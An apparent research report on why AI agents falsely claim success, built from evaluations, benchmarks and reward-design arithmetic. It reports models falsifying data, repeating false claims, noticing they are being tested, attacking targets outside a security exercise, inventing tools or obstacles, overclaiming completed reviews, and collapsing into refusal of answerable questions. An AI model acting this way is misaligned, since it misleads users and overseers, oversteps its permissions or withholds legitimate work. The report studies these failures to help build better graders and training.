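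The other reason is that Astra may recognise tests. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but the exclusion would miss cases where a model was aware and didn't write it down. In the hard security exercises, Astra often reasoned about whether the task was impossible on purpose. This is a problem for every benchmark built on infeasible tasks, including ImpossibleBench, because a model that suspects a planted trap may behave better than it would with a tool that is actually broken.

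Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a person or held back a correction. In 41% to 51% of Astra's samples at the two highest reasoning settings, Apollo found signs that the model was aware of being tested. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

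The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated security exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been switched on by accident. Astra acted against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. The institute doesn't yet know how far Astra acted this way because it suspected a simulation. If that was the reason, the results are a weaker guide to its behaviour in real work; otherwise, OpenAI's tests of boundaries missed something important.

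Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly meets the conditions under which METR, in its remark about Sol, expected to become more concerned. Astra shows much less overt misbehaviour, its reasoning gives monitors less information, and it mentions evaluation more often. The broken-search result makes a wholly pessimistic reading unlikely, since admitting that a tool is missing helps the user whether or not the model suspects a test. But nobody has yet compared Astra's reports with the true outcomes of a large sample of real, unsupervised work.

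### Why comparisons between releases seldom identify a cause

OpenAI reports many changes between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. The system card also describes training on worked examples of how the model should behave. Any of these changes could have reduced false claims. Stricter grading would be the most relevant to the argument about outcome rewards, but the published comparisons don't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

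Random variation would be a further problem even if only one thing had changed. Feng and colleagues' twenty small models all had the same training recipe, but the share of failures they didn't admit varied more than sevenfold. That is a larger difference than Astra's fourfold advantage on coding deception. However, large models with several kinds of training may vary much less between training runs, and luck is a less likely explanation for a consistent improvement across many separate tests.

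The comparisons that isolate a cause keep the model fixed and change its circumstances. Stricter wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's workarounds on the short impossible problems, and a few words about internet access had much the same effect on Astra's attacks in the institute's exercises. In OpenAI's tests of office and browser work, giving GPT-5.6 Sol a policy on when to ask for confirmation cut harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. These effects are as large as many of the differences between models, so two evaluators can report very different rates for the same model and both be right.

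Developers can do better because they have copies of a model saved at points during its training. OpenAI already uses such copies to track how often the model's chain of thought mentions grading, reward or monitoring, and found that this rose slightly during Astra's training, by an amount that varied between datasets. Running the broken-search test on the same copies would show whether the model became more or less likely to stay silent about the missing tool during reinforcement learning. The test still couldn't separate the effects of outcome rewards from those of penalties and other signals in the same training. That would require training a second copy of the model with one signal removed, which is affordable for a model with 1.5 billion parameters but very expensive for one like Astra.

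## Could something other than outcome rewards explain the false claims?

Several other causes, each implying different predictions, could lead an agent to claim success after a failed run. Most of them could affect a model with no outcome training. The model may be imitating human writing, in which most accounts of a task end with the task done. Training on human approval may have favoured good news. The model may not notice that its work failed, or may have lost the record of what it did partway through a long run. It may also fill gaps in its information by improvising as if it were a human assistant.

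| Explanation | Where false claims should be common | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards | After this training more than before it, especially if the grader relied on the final message | Graders that check the work itself |
| Imitation of human text | Already present before any reinforcement learning | More examples of honest failure reports |
| Human approval | On work that people can't easily check | Giving the people who rate answers more time and evidence |
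| Failure to notice | On failures that produce no error message | Showing the model evidence of the failure |
| Loss of context | After software has condensed the history of a long run | Keeping the full history |
| Filling in a role | On questions about the agent's own activities, even if a false answer gains nothing | Accurate information about what the agent is and did |

These explanations can also combine. For example, a model could learn the phrase "all tests pass" from human text, and a lenient grader could then make it more common.

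### Customer-service agents that report work they have not done

In the Tau2-bench benchmark, an agent handles simulated customer requests, such as changing a flight or refunding an order, while another program plays the customer. An automatic check then compares the final state of the records with the correct one. In the workshop paper *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected 9,876 graded runs by eight recent models from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Of these runs, 1,730 had failed.

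Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's final message for set phrases. Wording such as "successfully" or "all set" marked a false success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human agent marked an honest failure. Messages that matched both lists or neither counted as ambiguous.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
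| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 11% of success claims would be false in the airline domain, 12% in retail and 0.4% in telecom.

The same eight models produced all three rows, so a difference in training can't explain the gap between telecom and the other domains. If false successes were as common among telecom failures as among airline failures, there would have been about 200 of them, but Advani found only 15. In airline and retail, only the agent can change the records, whereas in telecom the simulated customer can independently check whether the service works.

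The gap suggests that independent checking of the result matters a great deal. A customer who replies that the phone still doesn't work gives the agent evidence that it can hardly miss, so the gap fits the failure-to-notice explanation. But an agent that learned to claim success from outcome rewards might also stop when someone contradicts the claim. Advani treats the effect of checking as a hypothesis, because the benchmark has only one domain with this kind of check, and that domain differs from the others in more than one way. For example, if telecom agents more often hand difficult cases to a person, the phrase search would count more honest failures there whether or not anyone had checked the result.

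The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to around 30–35% for the two Anthropic models and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Advani found that the Qwen model's reasoning explained why the requested action should have worked and then declared it done, without checking the records. The range shows that high rates aren't inevitable, but the developers differ in too many ways for it to identify the cause.

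The labels are imperfect. Human judgement matched the phrase search in 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures, but the sample left out ambiguous messages. The search also doesn't check whether the agent did what it claimed. If an agent cancels a booking against the airline's policy and says so, the run fails and the message matches, even though the statement is true. Human reviewers read the whole run, so their agreement with the search limits how common such errors could be, but doesn't rule them out.

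The automatic check can also be wrong. In *Terminal-World* (2026), which builds training tasks for command-line agents, four language models reviewed 300 runs that had failed the automatic check and, by majority vote, judged the task complete in 67.7% of them. Some of the checks were probably too strict, but language models are also poor at spotting false success, as Advani's next experiment showed.

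### How judges respond to a confident message

Advani asked five language models to judge runs from tau2-bench and scored the models by AUROC, which here is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.640 when Advani removed the agent's final message and 0.576 with the message included. Giving the judge the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't help. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found a similar weakness with a single prompt on other data.

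The judges also tended to rate runs that honestly reported failure as more likely to have failed than runs that falsely claimed success, although both had failed. The AUROC for telling false successes from honest failures was between 0.18 and 0.30, so the judge rated the honest run as more likely to have failed in 70–82% of comparisons.

In a small follow-up test, GPT-4o rewrote the final messages of honestly reported failures as confident claims of completion, with the rest of each run unchanged. Two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs, or 24%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 14% and 39%. Even 14% would be a substantial reward for lying in training that relied on such a judge alone.

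These results make fallible graders a more plausible cause, whether the grader is a language model or a person short of time. They don't show that such graders caused the false claims on tau2-bench, because Advani tested the judges as monitors and didn't train any agents with them.

A much simpler detector, which Advani trained on word patterns in labelled runs, did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If a company reviewed only the 10% of runs that looked most suspicious, it would catch 72% of false successes with the detector and 13% with the best judge, though half of the runs the detector flagged would be false alarms. The detector's AUROC fell to about 0.69 or lower when it moved between airline and retail, so it had learned how false claims tend to sound in one domain and could not check whether a claim was true.

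### Older models also claimed success

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for payments, email, shopping and music. An AppWorld agent can finish by writing a status of success or failure to a database, so the labels don't depend on phrases in a message. Programmed tests check whether the apps are in the right state. The agent had written success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status.

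The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which predate the reasoning models that developers trained heavily on outcomes. The rate of false success claims ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder, so agents can often make such claims without heavy outcome training. That training may still make false claims more common, but Advani had no heavily trained versions of these models to compare. The 75.8% also can't serve as a baseline for the tau2-bench figures, because the models, tasks and reporting methods differ.

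The figure also depends on which agents and runs Advani counted. AppWorld had four agent designs, and two of them never reported failure in the 2,602 runs where they wrote a status. Advani excluded these two because their status carried no information. If the software around a model always records success, the status is weak evidence of the model's honesty. In the other two designs, 1,042 runs stopped without writing a status. Counting these as failures without a false claim would lower the rate from 75.8% to about 49%.

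Human approval remains a possible cause, since developers commonly tune chat models such as GPT-4o on people's ratings. As this explanation predicts, Wen and colleagues found that models trained on a more accurate reward misled human judges far less often when the models' answers were wrong. But Chandna and colleagues later found bugs in that work, so it is weak support. Imitation of human text could also explain the AppWorld result, because these models learned from human text before any other training.

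### Does the agent know that it failed?

An agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded can make a false claim without any incentive to mislead. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge their own work on 100 difficult software tasks. After one copy of a model wrote a fix, another copy read the task, explored the changed code and estimated the chance that the fix was correct.

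| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates hardly separated good fixes from bad ones, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. Under the standard review prompt, 72% of estimates for failed fixes were 0.7 or higher. An agent that announced success whenever it was at least 70% confident would therefore falsely claim success on most of its failures. When the researchers told the reviewing copy to look for bugs, the share of failed fixes with estimates of 0.7 or higher fell to 45%.

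The reviewing copy could not run the code and had not done the work itself. An agent that has just seen its tests fail has better evidence, so these figures probably overstate how often agents are unaware of failure when they write a final message. Kaddour and colleagues also tested only finished models, so their results don't rule out that training caused some of the overconfidence.

Agents often don't look for the evidence they need. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, describes an agent that declared its training pipeline to be in a strong state when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. The agent made its optimistic statements after changing code or launching a job, before checking any results. Similarly, on AppWorld's easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls to the apps on average, compared with 37 for agents that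 reported failure. Many false successes came from runs that read data and never changed anything.

Among AppWorld failures with an explicit status, agents also falsely claimed success more often on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%). This doesn't fit well with a simple version of the outcome-reward explanation, in which agents are more tempted to make false claims when real success is harder to reach. It makes more sense if agents check their work less when a task looks easy.

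In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical environments, many false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress. These agents may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. Agents also often failed to report real successes. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but didn't report it in 201 of them, often continuing to move instead. An agent that overclaims only because claims earn reward should have no trouble reporting a real success, so at least this model probably struggled to recognise when it had finished.

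Poor recognition is a less convincing explanation for the results of Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked twelve recent models to review collections of documents or code and report the scope of their review. The tasks were feasible, and the prompts did not encourage the agents to hide anything. The researchers used the recorded tool calls to check which files each agent had seen. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

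Agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 53% of these incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, in 27% it didn't mention the missed files, and in 20% it admitted missing them. The combined rate of false claims and omissions ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely reported a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

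Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. An agent that doesn't keep count might honestly overlook one file among many, but such mistakes should become rarer as the unread share grows. The similar rates suggest that many of these agents made the claim without checking their own records, which contained the information they needed.

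Smyth and colleagues built the scenarios to stress-test thorough reviewing, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work. They offer two explanations but tested neither. The first is that training may have rewarded a convincing summary over an honest one. The second is that the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported, so the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. A model could then learn to write the claim at the end of every task, and the mistake would show only when a task became long or tedious. In that case, even a perfect grader could leave a model that overclaims, because training would have included no false claims to penalise.

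### Forgetting what happened in a long run

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a run gets too long, the software around the model often replaces the earlier steps with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary wrongly recorded the exchange-rate agent's attempted download as finished, the agent could later report success in good faith.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that an agent reading such a summary can't tell facts that the environment established from guesses that the summariser added. In 29 of 35 failed runs analysed, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. The errors that annotators look for in *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a test of compaction, include claiming that a pending task is complete.

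Compaction can also have the opposite effect. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared what an agent would do next from the same point in a task when given either a summary or the full history. The difference was clearest when nothing remained to be done: the agent more often kept acting or added unnecessary content if it had the summary. The study couldn't fully separate the effects of missing information, a distorted record of progress, and the agent's poor use of what the summary retained.

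Loss of context probably causes some false claims in very long runs, but it can't explain many of the results in this report. Smyth and colleagues chose collections that fit within each model's context limit, and the puzzles Feng and colleagues used involved no earlier history that a model could lose.

### The dispute over o3

In 2025, contributors to an online AI safety forum argued over why o3 claimed to have done things it could not have done. Besides the laptop claim that Transluce reported, users said the model claimed to have spent a weekend reading documents, or to have made several phone calls in eight seconds to check details about a café.

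One contributor argued that many of these claims were not lies in the usual sense. A user who has just waited 36 seconds for an answer won't believe that it took a weekend, and the model would gain nothing if they did. But a person given the same documents might truthfully say that it did. On this view, o3 was improvising a human character from incomplete information, as a model does when it continues a piece of text. Another participant explained that a chat model still writes the next lines of a transcript between a user and an assistant. The assistant in that transcript does many human things, such as writing emails and expressing sympathy, so it will also mention its weekend unless training specifically discourages it. The first contributor conceded that false claims about a laptop or phone calls could benefit the model.

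The opposing contributor thought training was the simplest explanation. If o3 had learned to exploit language models that graded its answers, it would make exactly these claims, including the one about the weekend. A grader might, for instance, give credit for apparent thoroughness. The contributor also noted that o3 had openly taken shortcuts in METR's tests, and that such cases take a lot of work to find, so many could have gone unnoticed during training.

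The absurdity of the weekend claim is good evidence that o3 was not trying to deceive that particular user. It is weaker evidence about where the habit came from, because a habit that a grader once rewarded can persist where it is useless. But this makes the grader explanation hard to refute, since it fits useful and useless lies equally well. The two explanations do differ in what they imply about earlier versions of o3. If the model was improvising, such claims should have been about as common before its reinforcement learning. If it was exploiting graders, they should have increased during training, mostly in forms that make the work look more complete.

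Unlike forum members, OpenAI had access to those earlier versions. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributes o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. This supports the grader explanation for o3, although it is the developer's own account. Improvisation may still explain why the model first made such claims, since a grader can only reward a false claim that the model already sometimes makes.

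### A test that would separate the causes

The most useful comparison would test one model before and after outcome training on the same tasks, all of which both versions fail, because training also changes which tasks a model fails. In a hypothetical example, a model starts with 50 obvious failures, of which it misreports 10%, and 50 subtle ones, of which it misreports 60%, or 35% overall. Training then teaches it to solve 40 of the tasks it had obviously failed. It now misreports 1 of the 10 remaining obvious failures and 30 of the 50 subtle ones, or 52% overall. The rate of false claims has risen by about half, although the model is no more likely to misreport any particular failure.

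Infeasible tasks avoid the problem because every version fails them. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such tasks. They asked questions that required a missing tool, such as what time it was in a particular town, and a language model judged whether the model made up a tool and its output. In a second set of questions, the model had only an irrelevant tool. They trained one copy to reason before using tools and another to use tools directly, with the same data and reward.

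| Version | Invented a tool when it had none | Misused or invented a tool when it had an irrelevant one | Training task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to use tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The same reward had a small effect without a reasoning step and a very large one with it. Yin and colleagues conclude that inventing tools is associated more with reasoning than with reinforcement learning in general. A version trained to imitate the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also invented tools 74.3% of the time, so a model can learn to do this by copying text.

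The case that outcome rewards cause the false claims is not quite that weak, however. The copy trained without reasoning gained much less on its training task, so it may have changed less overall. DeepSeek-R1 had itself been through outcome training, so a model trained to imitate it could have picked up its habits. Yin and colleagues also report only one figure for each version, and inventing a tool is not quite the same as claiming that a failed task succeeded. The comparison by Feng and colleagues is the closest existing test of whether models admit failure, but it used short puzzles and couldn't show whether a model that stayed silent had missed its error.

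A fuller test would train several copies of an agent from the same starting point. An exact grader that ignores the final message would score one group, and a language model that reads the message would score the other. If false claims increased only in the second group, fallible graders would be the likely cause. If they increased in both, the cause would probably be something in outcome training itself, such as the reward for persistence. If the starting model already made as many false claims as either group, the cause would lie in earlier training or in the agent's software.

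In some of its failed runs, each version should also see the checker's verdict just before it writes the final message. If it then reports the failure, it had probably missed it before, but if it still claims success, something else explains the false claim. Comparing runs of the same tasks with the full history and with a summary would measure the effect of lost context.

The main obstacle is the number of training runs needed. If disclosure rates varied as much between identical runs as Feng and colleagues found, it would take about 27 trained copies to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change from the starting model at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing two groups would take about twice as many copies in each.

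## How much credit does an honest report need?

An honest failure report has to earn more reward than the agent can expect from presenting its work as finished. The credit it needs depends on how likely the work is to be right, the penalty for a failed attempt, and how often the grader passes failed work.

Suppose a success earns 1 and an honest report earns r. An agent that presents its work as finished loses k if the work fails the check. If the work has a chance p of passing, presenting it as finished earns on average

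p − (1 − p) × k

and an honest report earns more than that when

p < (r + k) / (1 + k)

The right-hand side is the reporting threshold.

| Credit for a report (r) | Cost of a failed attempt (k) | Report when the chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (never report) |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.65 |

The top row is the plain outcome reward, under which trying again was always better than stopping. Credit and penalty both raise the threshold, and one can replace the other. For example, a credit of 0.3 with a penalty of 1 leads to the same choices as a credit of 0.65 with no penalty.

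The idea predates language models. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, traces it to Chow's 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to classify. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) applies it to language models, with an adjustable penalty for wrong answers. It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help, which gives a confidence threshold for answering of 50%, and a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, which gives 99%.

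The exchange-rate agent has detected that its file is missing, so it has almost no chance of an honest success. If the grader catches every false success claim, even a tiny credit for an honest report makes reporting the better choice. But the workaround of using remembered rates passed the tests 30% of the time, so the credit has to be above 0.3 to make reporting better than the workaround, unless failed attempts are also penalized.

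### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The top row of the table is also the core of an argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). If a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model believes. It always scores 0, while some answer has at least a small chance of being right. Students follow the same logic when they guess on an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

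The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, gave no credit for "I don't know". Their main concern is that developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by these scores, and so may select models that guess even if no single training reward favours guessing.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, so that a model knows when a guess is worthwhile. They tried this with four leading models on 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this method lowered every model's score, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the prompt stated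 a rule equivalent to losing a point for each error, the same method raised every score, with Gemini 3 Pro rising from 0.46 to 0.55.

A developer who ranks models by accuracy would therefore reject a technique that reduces false answers. The experiment didn't train any models, though, so it can't show how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. Agents can also report failure after trying, an option that the factual questions lacked.

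### False passes raise the price

A grader that passes some failures makes false success claims more valuable. If it passes a share f of failed attempts and there is no cost for failing, an honest report earns more only when

p < (r − f) / (1 − f)

If an honest report of failure earns a credit r of 0.3 and the grader's false-pass rate f is 0.2, reporting failure has the higher expected reward only when the agent's chance of success is below 0.125. With an exact grader, that threshold would be 0.3. At a 20% chance of success, for example, claiming success has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.3 for reporting failure. If f is higher than r, claiming success has the higher expected reward even when the agent is certain that it failed.

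Adding a penalty k raises the threshold. The same formula holds with r replaced by (r + k) / (1 + k), so a credit of 0.3, a penalty of 1 and a false-pass rate of 0.2 give a threshold of about 0.56. The agent has a reason to report failure only if (r + k) / (1 + k) is greater than f.

On the hard set of computer-use runs described earlier, even Claude Opus 4.8 accepted slightly more than 30% of failures, so a credit of 0.3 alone would give an agent no reason to report failure. GPT-4o accepted failures at a much higher rate, so the credit would have to be paired with a penalty of more than about 3.

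Large penalties cause trouble when the judge also rejects good work. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 30.2% of the real successes in that set. With a penalty of 3, an agent that had certainly succeeded would expect a reward of about −0.2 for saying so, and would do better to falsely report a failure if the judge accepted that report.

A developer also should not rely on a false-pass rate measured before training. Training reinforces false claims that the grader accepts, so the rate may rise as the agent learns which ones pass.

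### Too much credit teaches the agent to give up

If every honest report earned 1, failing would pay as well as succeeding and nothing would reward the work. Below 1, an agent that tries and then honestly reports any failure still collects the credit, so trying costs it only the effort. If the effort costs c, trying is worthwhile when

p > c / (1 − r)

With an effort penalty of 0.02, an agent that gets a credit of 0.3 for an honest report skips tasks it would solve less than about 3% of the time. With a credit of 0.9, it skips tasks it would solve less than 20% of the time.

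An agent that doesn't notice its failures has more reason to give up early, because it loses the credit for an honest report whenever it wrongly claims success. If we ignore effort, an agent that never notices its failures should stop early on any task where its chance of success is below the full threshold of 0.3. An agent that notices 80% of its failures should stop early only when that chance is below about 0.08. Better checking therefore makes the same credit much less likely to encourage giving up early.

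Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed credit for refusing. A model trained this way from scratch got 49% of questions right with no credit for refusing, but refused 99.9% of them when the credit was 0.05. Answering with 49% accuracy would have earned about ten times as much as refusing. Early in training, though, the model was probably so poor at searching that refusing earned more, and after that it produced almost no answers for training to reinforce.

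The results were less extreme when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of successful searching.

| Credit for refusing | Questions refused | Right, of all questions | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 55% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 49% | 65% |
| 0.4 | 34% | 47% | 71% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 44% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 43% | 75% |

More credit made the fine-tuned model's answers more reliable, but the model gave fewer right answers overall. At a credit of 0.8, it should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right, yet it was right on only 75% of the questions it answered. Its average reward was about 0.78, slightly less than the 0.8 it would have earned by refusing everything. It therefore answered too often at 0.8, whereas the model trained from scratch refused far too often at a credit of 0.05.

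To test whether a model gives up too easily, it is better to make it attempt the tasks it declined than to look only at its refusal rate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) did this by blocking the words that a trained model used to abstain. The model failed 86% of the tasks it had declined, compared with 58% of all tasks, so most of its refusals were reasonable, though it solved about one in seven of the tasks it had declined.

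Too much credit can also teach a model to invent problems. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two models to judge whether Python functions were correct. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward, as it would if the tests had missed the bug. Answering "buggy" earned a reward only if the model also gave an input that made the function fail. The researchers set this reward so that, at the models' starting skill, reporting a bug in a faulty function earned three times as much on average as calling it correct.

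After 100 training steps, the models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. With twice the average reward, the figures were 79% and 78%. Calling a correct program buggy was never rewarded, since no input could prove it. The models seem to have learned to say "buggy" about faulty programs and then said it about correct ones too. An agent could therefore start inventing obstacles on tasks where doing so has never been rewarded.

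### Paying for every failure or only for infeasible tasks

One way to avoid rewarding failure on feasible tasks is to reward honest reports of failure only when the task is infeasible. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes feasibility, which depends on the task and its environment, from success, which also depends on the agent. An agent can therefore fail a feasible task, and under this scheme, as with Shi and colleagues' unanswerable maths problems, it gets no reward for honestly reporting that failure.

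Suppose the agent thinks there is a chance u that the task is infeasible, and would succeed with chance s if it is feasible. With an exact grader and no cost for failed attempts, reporting that the task is infeasible earns u × r on average, and attempting it earns (1 − u) × s. Reporting is better when

u > s / (r + s)

If r is 1 and the agent solves half of its feasible tasks, it should report a task as infeasible once it puts the chance of that above one third. Full credit is safe here, unlike when every failure earns credit, because giving up on a task known to be solvable still earns 0.

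However, the threshold is lower for a less skilled agent. If an agent has tried everything and has only a 2% chance of solving the task even if it is feasible, it maximizes its expected reward by calling the task infeasible whenever it thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that it is. An agent that is 95% sure somebody else could do the job would therefore tell the user that it can't be done. The scheme rewards this claim even though the honest report would be "I couldn't do this."

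Subtracting 1 from the agent's reward when it wrongly calls a feasible task infeasible raises the two thresholds from 33% to 60% and from 2% to about 50%. That removes most of the incentive to invent an obstacle, but it doesn't reward an honest report on a hard, feasible task. Giving credit for every honestly reported failure does, provided the credit stays well below 1. A developer could combine the two by giving a small credit for any confirmed failure and a larger one for correctly identifying an infeasible task.

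Giving credit for a failure report only when the task is infeasible also requires knowing which tasks are infeasible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) creates infeasible tasks by running several agents on a task, finding the tools that every successful run used, and removing those tools. This could mislabel a task as infeasible if it can still be solved in a way that none of the agents tried. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, alter the environment of a solvable task to produce an infeasible version and score agents on both. An agent that always gives up then does well on the infeasible versions and badly on the solvable ones.

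Zhang and colleagues vary the credit by question. They first estimate the model's success rate p on each question, and in their best setting the starting credit is 1 − p^0.2. A question the model gets right half the time starts with a credit of 0.13, and one it gets right 5% of the time starts with 0.45. During training, they lower the credit if the model refuses more than expected and raise it if the model refuses less. Under the starting credits, the model should refuse questions it would get right less than about a quarter of the time. The developer has to estimate the success rates in advance, and the estimates go out of date as the model improves.

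### What the formula assumes

An agent that knows its chances of success can follow the threshold, but agents often misjudge their chances. When Kalai and colleagues stated rules equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero and would have done better by refusing every question. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate, though still useful for ranking tasks. Kaddour and colleagues recorded an average estimate of 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. An agent acting on that estimate would report only if the threshold were above 0.77, which requires a penalty of more than 2 when the credit is 0.3.

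Training reinforces whatever gets more reward, so it can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent can't accurately estimate its chance of success. But to teach the agent when to report failure, training needs some signal that separates likely successes from likely failures. An agent that solves 22% of its tasks and has no idea which ones maximises its reward by reporting failure on every task if the credit is 0.3, and on none if it is 0.2. No amount of credit would make this agent report failure only on the tasks it would fail.

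The formula also assumes that the grader recognises every honest report. If the grader credits only a share h of them, an honest report is worth h × r on average. Bottman and Oblomkov's coding model gave a valid failing input in 73.5% of its bug reports before training. The reward for a valid report therefore had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked verdict for reporting to be worth as much on average.

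Graders also need a rule for hedged messages, such as "the file should be complete, but it may not be". If that message earns full marks when the work passes and credit for honest reporting when it fails, the agent gets the most reward by hedging every time, and the user learns nothing from the hedge.

Even with a capable agent and a good grader, training may not find the best policy, partly because group comparison gives a report credit only relative to the other runs. In the earlier group of three successes, two honest reports, two false claims and a silent ending, a credit of 0.3 for each honest report raises the average reward to 0.45. The honest reports then get an advantage of −0.15 and the other failures −0.45. In a group of eight failures that includes two honest reports, the honest reports get +0.225 and the rest −0.075, so the model now learns to favour honesty from groups that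 gave it no training signal under outcome rewards.

*TruthRL* (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It found that abstention rose during training in groups with no right answer and fell in groups with at least one. With the same rewards, *KARL* (2026) found that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominated what the model learned about abstaining, and it describes a collapse into abstention.

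*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a collapse can spread to questions the model can answer. When many questions in the mixture are hard, answering loses points on average, so training pushes down the model's general tendency to answer, which affects every question. The size of each push depends on a × (1 − a), where a is the probability of answering, so it shrinks to almost nothing as the model approaches total refusal. The most common form of reference anchoring contains the same factor, so it fades too, and little remains to pull the model back toward answering.

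They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions that the model usually got right. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%, although it was still right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 100%. The probability also collapsed in a single larger model, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers chose a mix of questions in which answering everything would lose points, so a training set with more solvable tasks might avoid the problem.

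The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which discards the size of the reward difference. If only one run in a group answers and the rest abstain, a wrong answer loses as much as a right one would gain, whether the designer set the penalty for an error at 1 or 9. The confidence threshold for answering therefore moves to 50%. A developer who sets a penalty of 9 to make the model answer only when it is 90% sure would get a model that learns to answer when it is 51% sure.

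Bottman and Oblomkov found that success rates can also shift the threshold during training. On logic puzzles, they compared a reward for correct proofs with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start. When the credit for honesty was just below the break-even point, all four models rewarded for correct proofs first became less honest, then recovered as their proofs improved enough to make honesty the better-rewarded choice. Every model trained with the lottery ended up bluffing. A credit that looks slightly too small can therefore work if the agent gets better at earning it, and the expected reward at the start doesn't determine how training ends.

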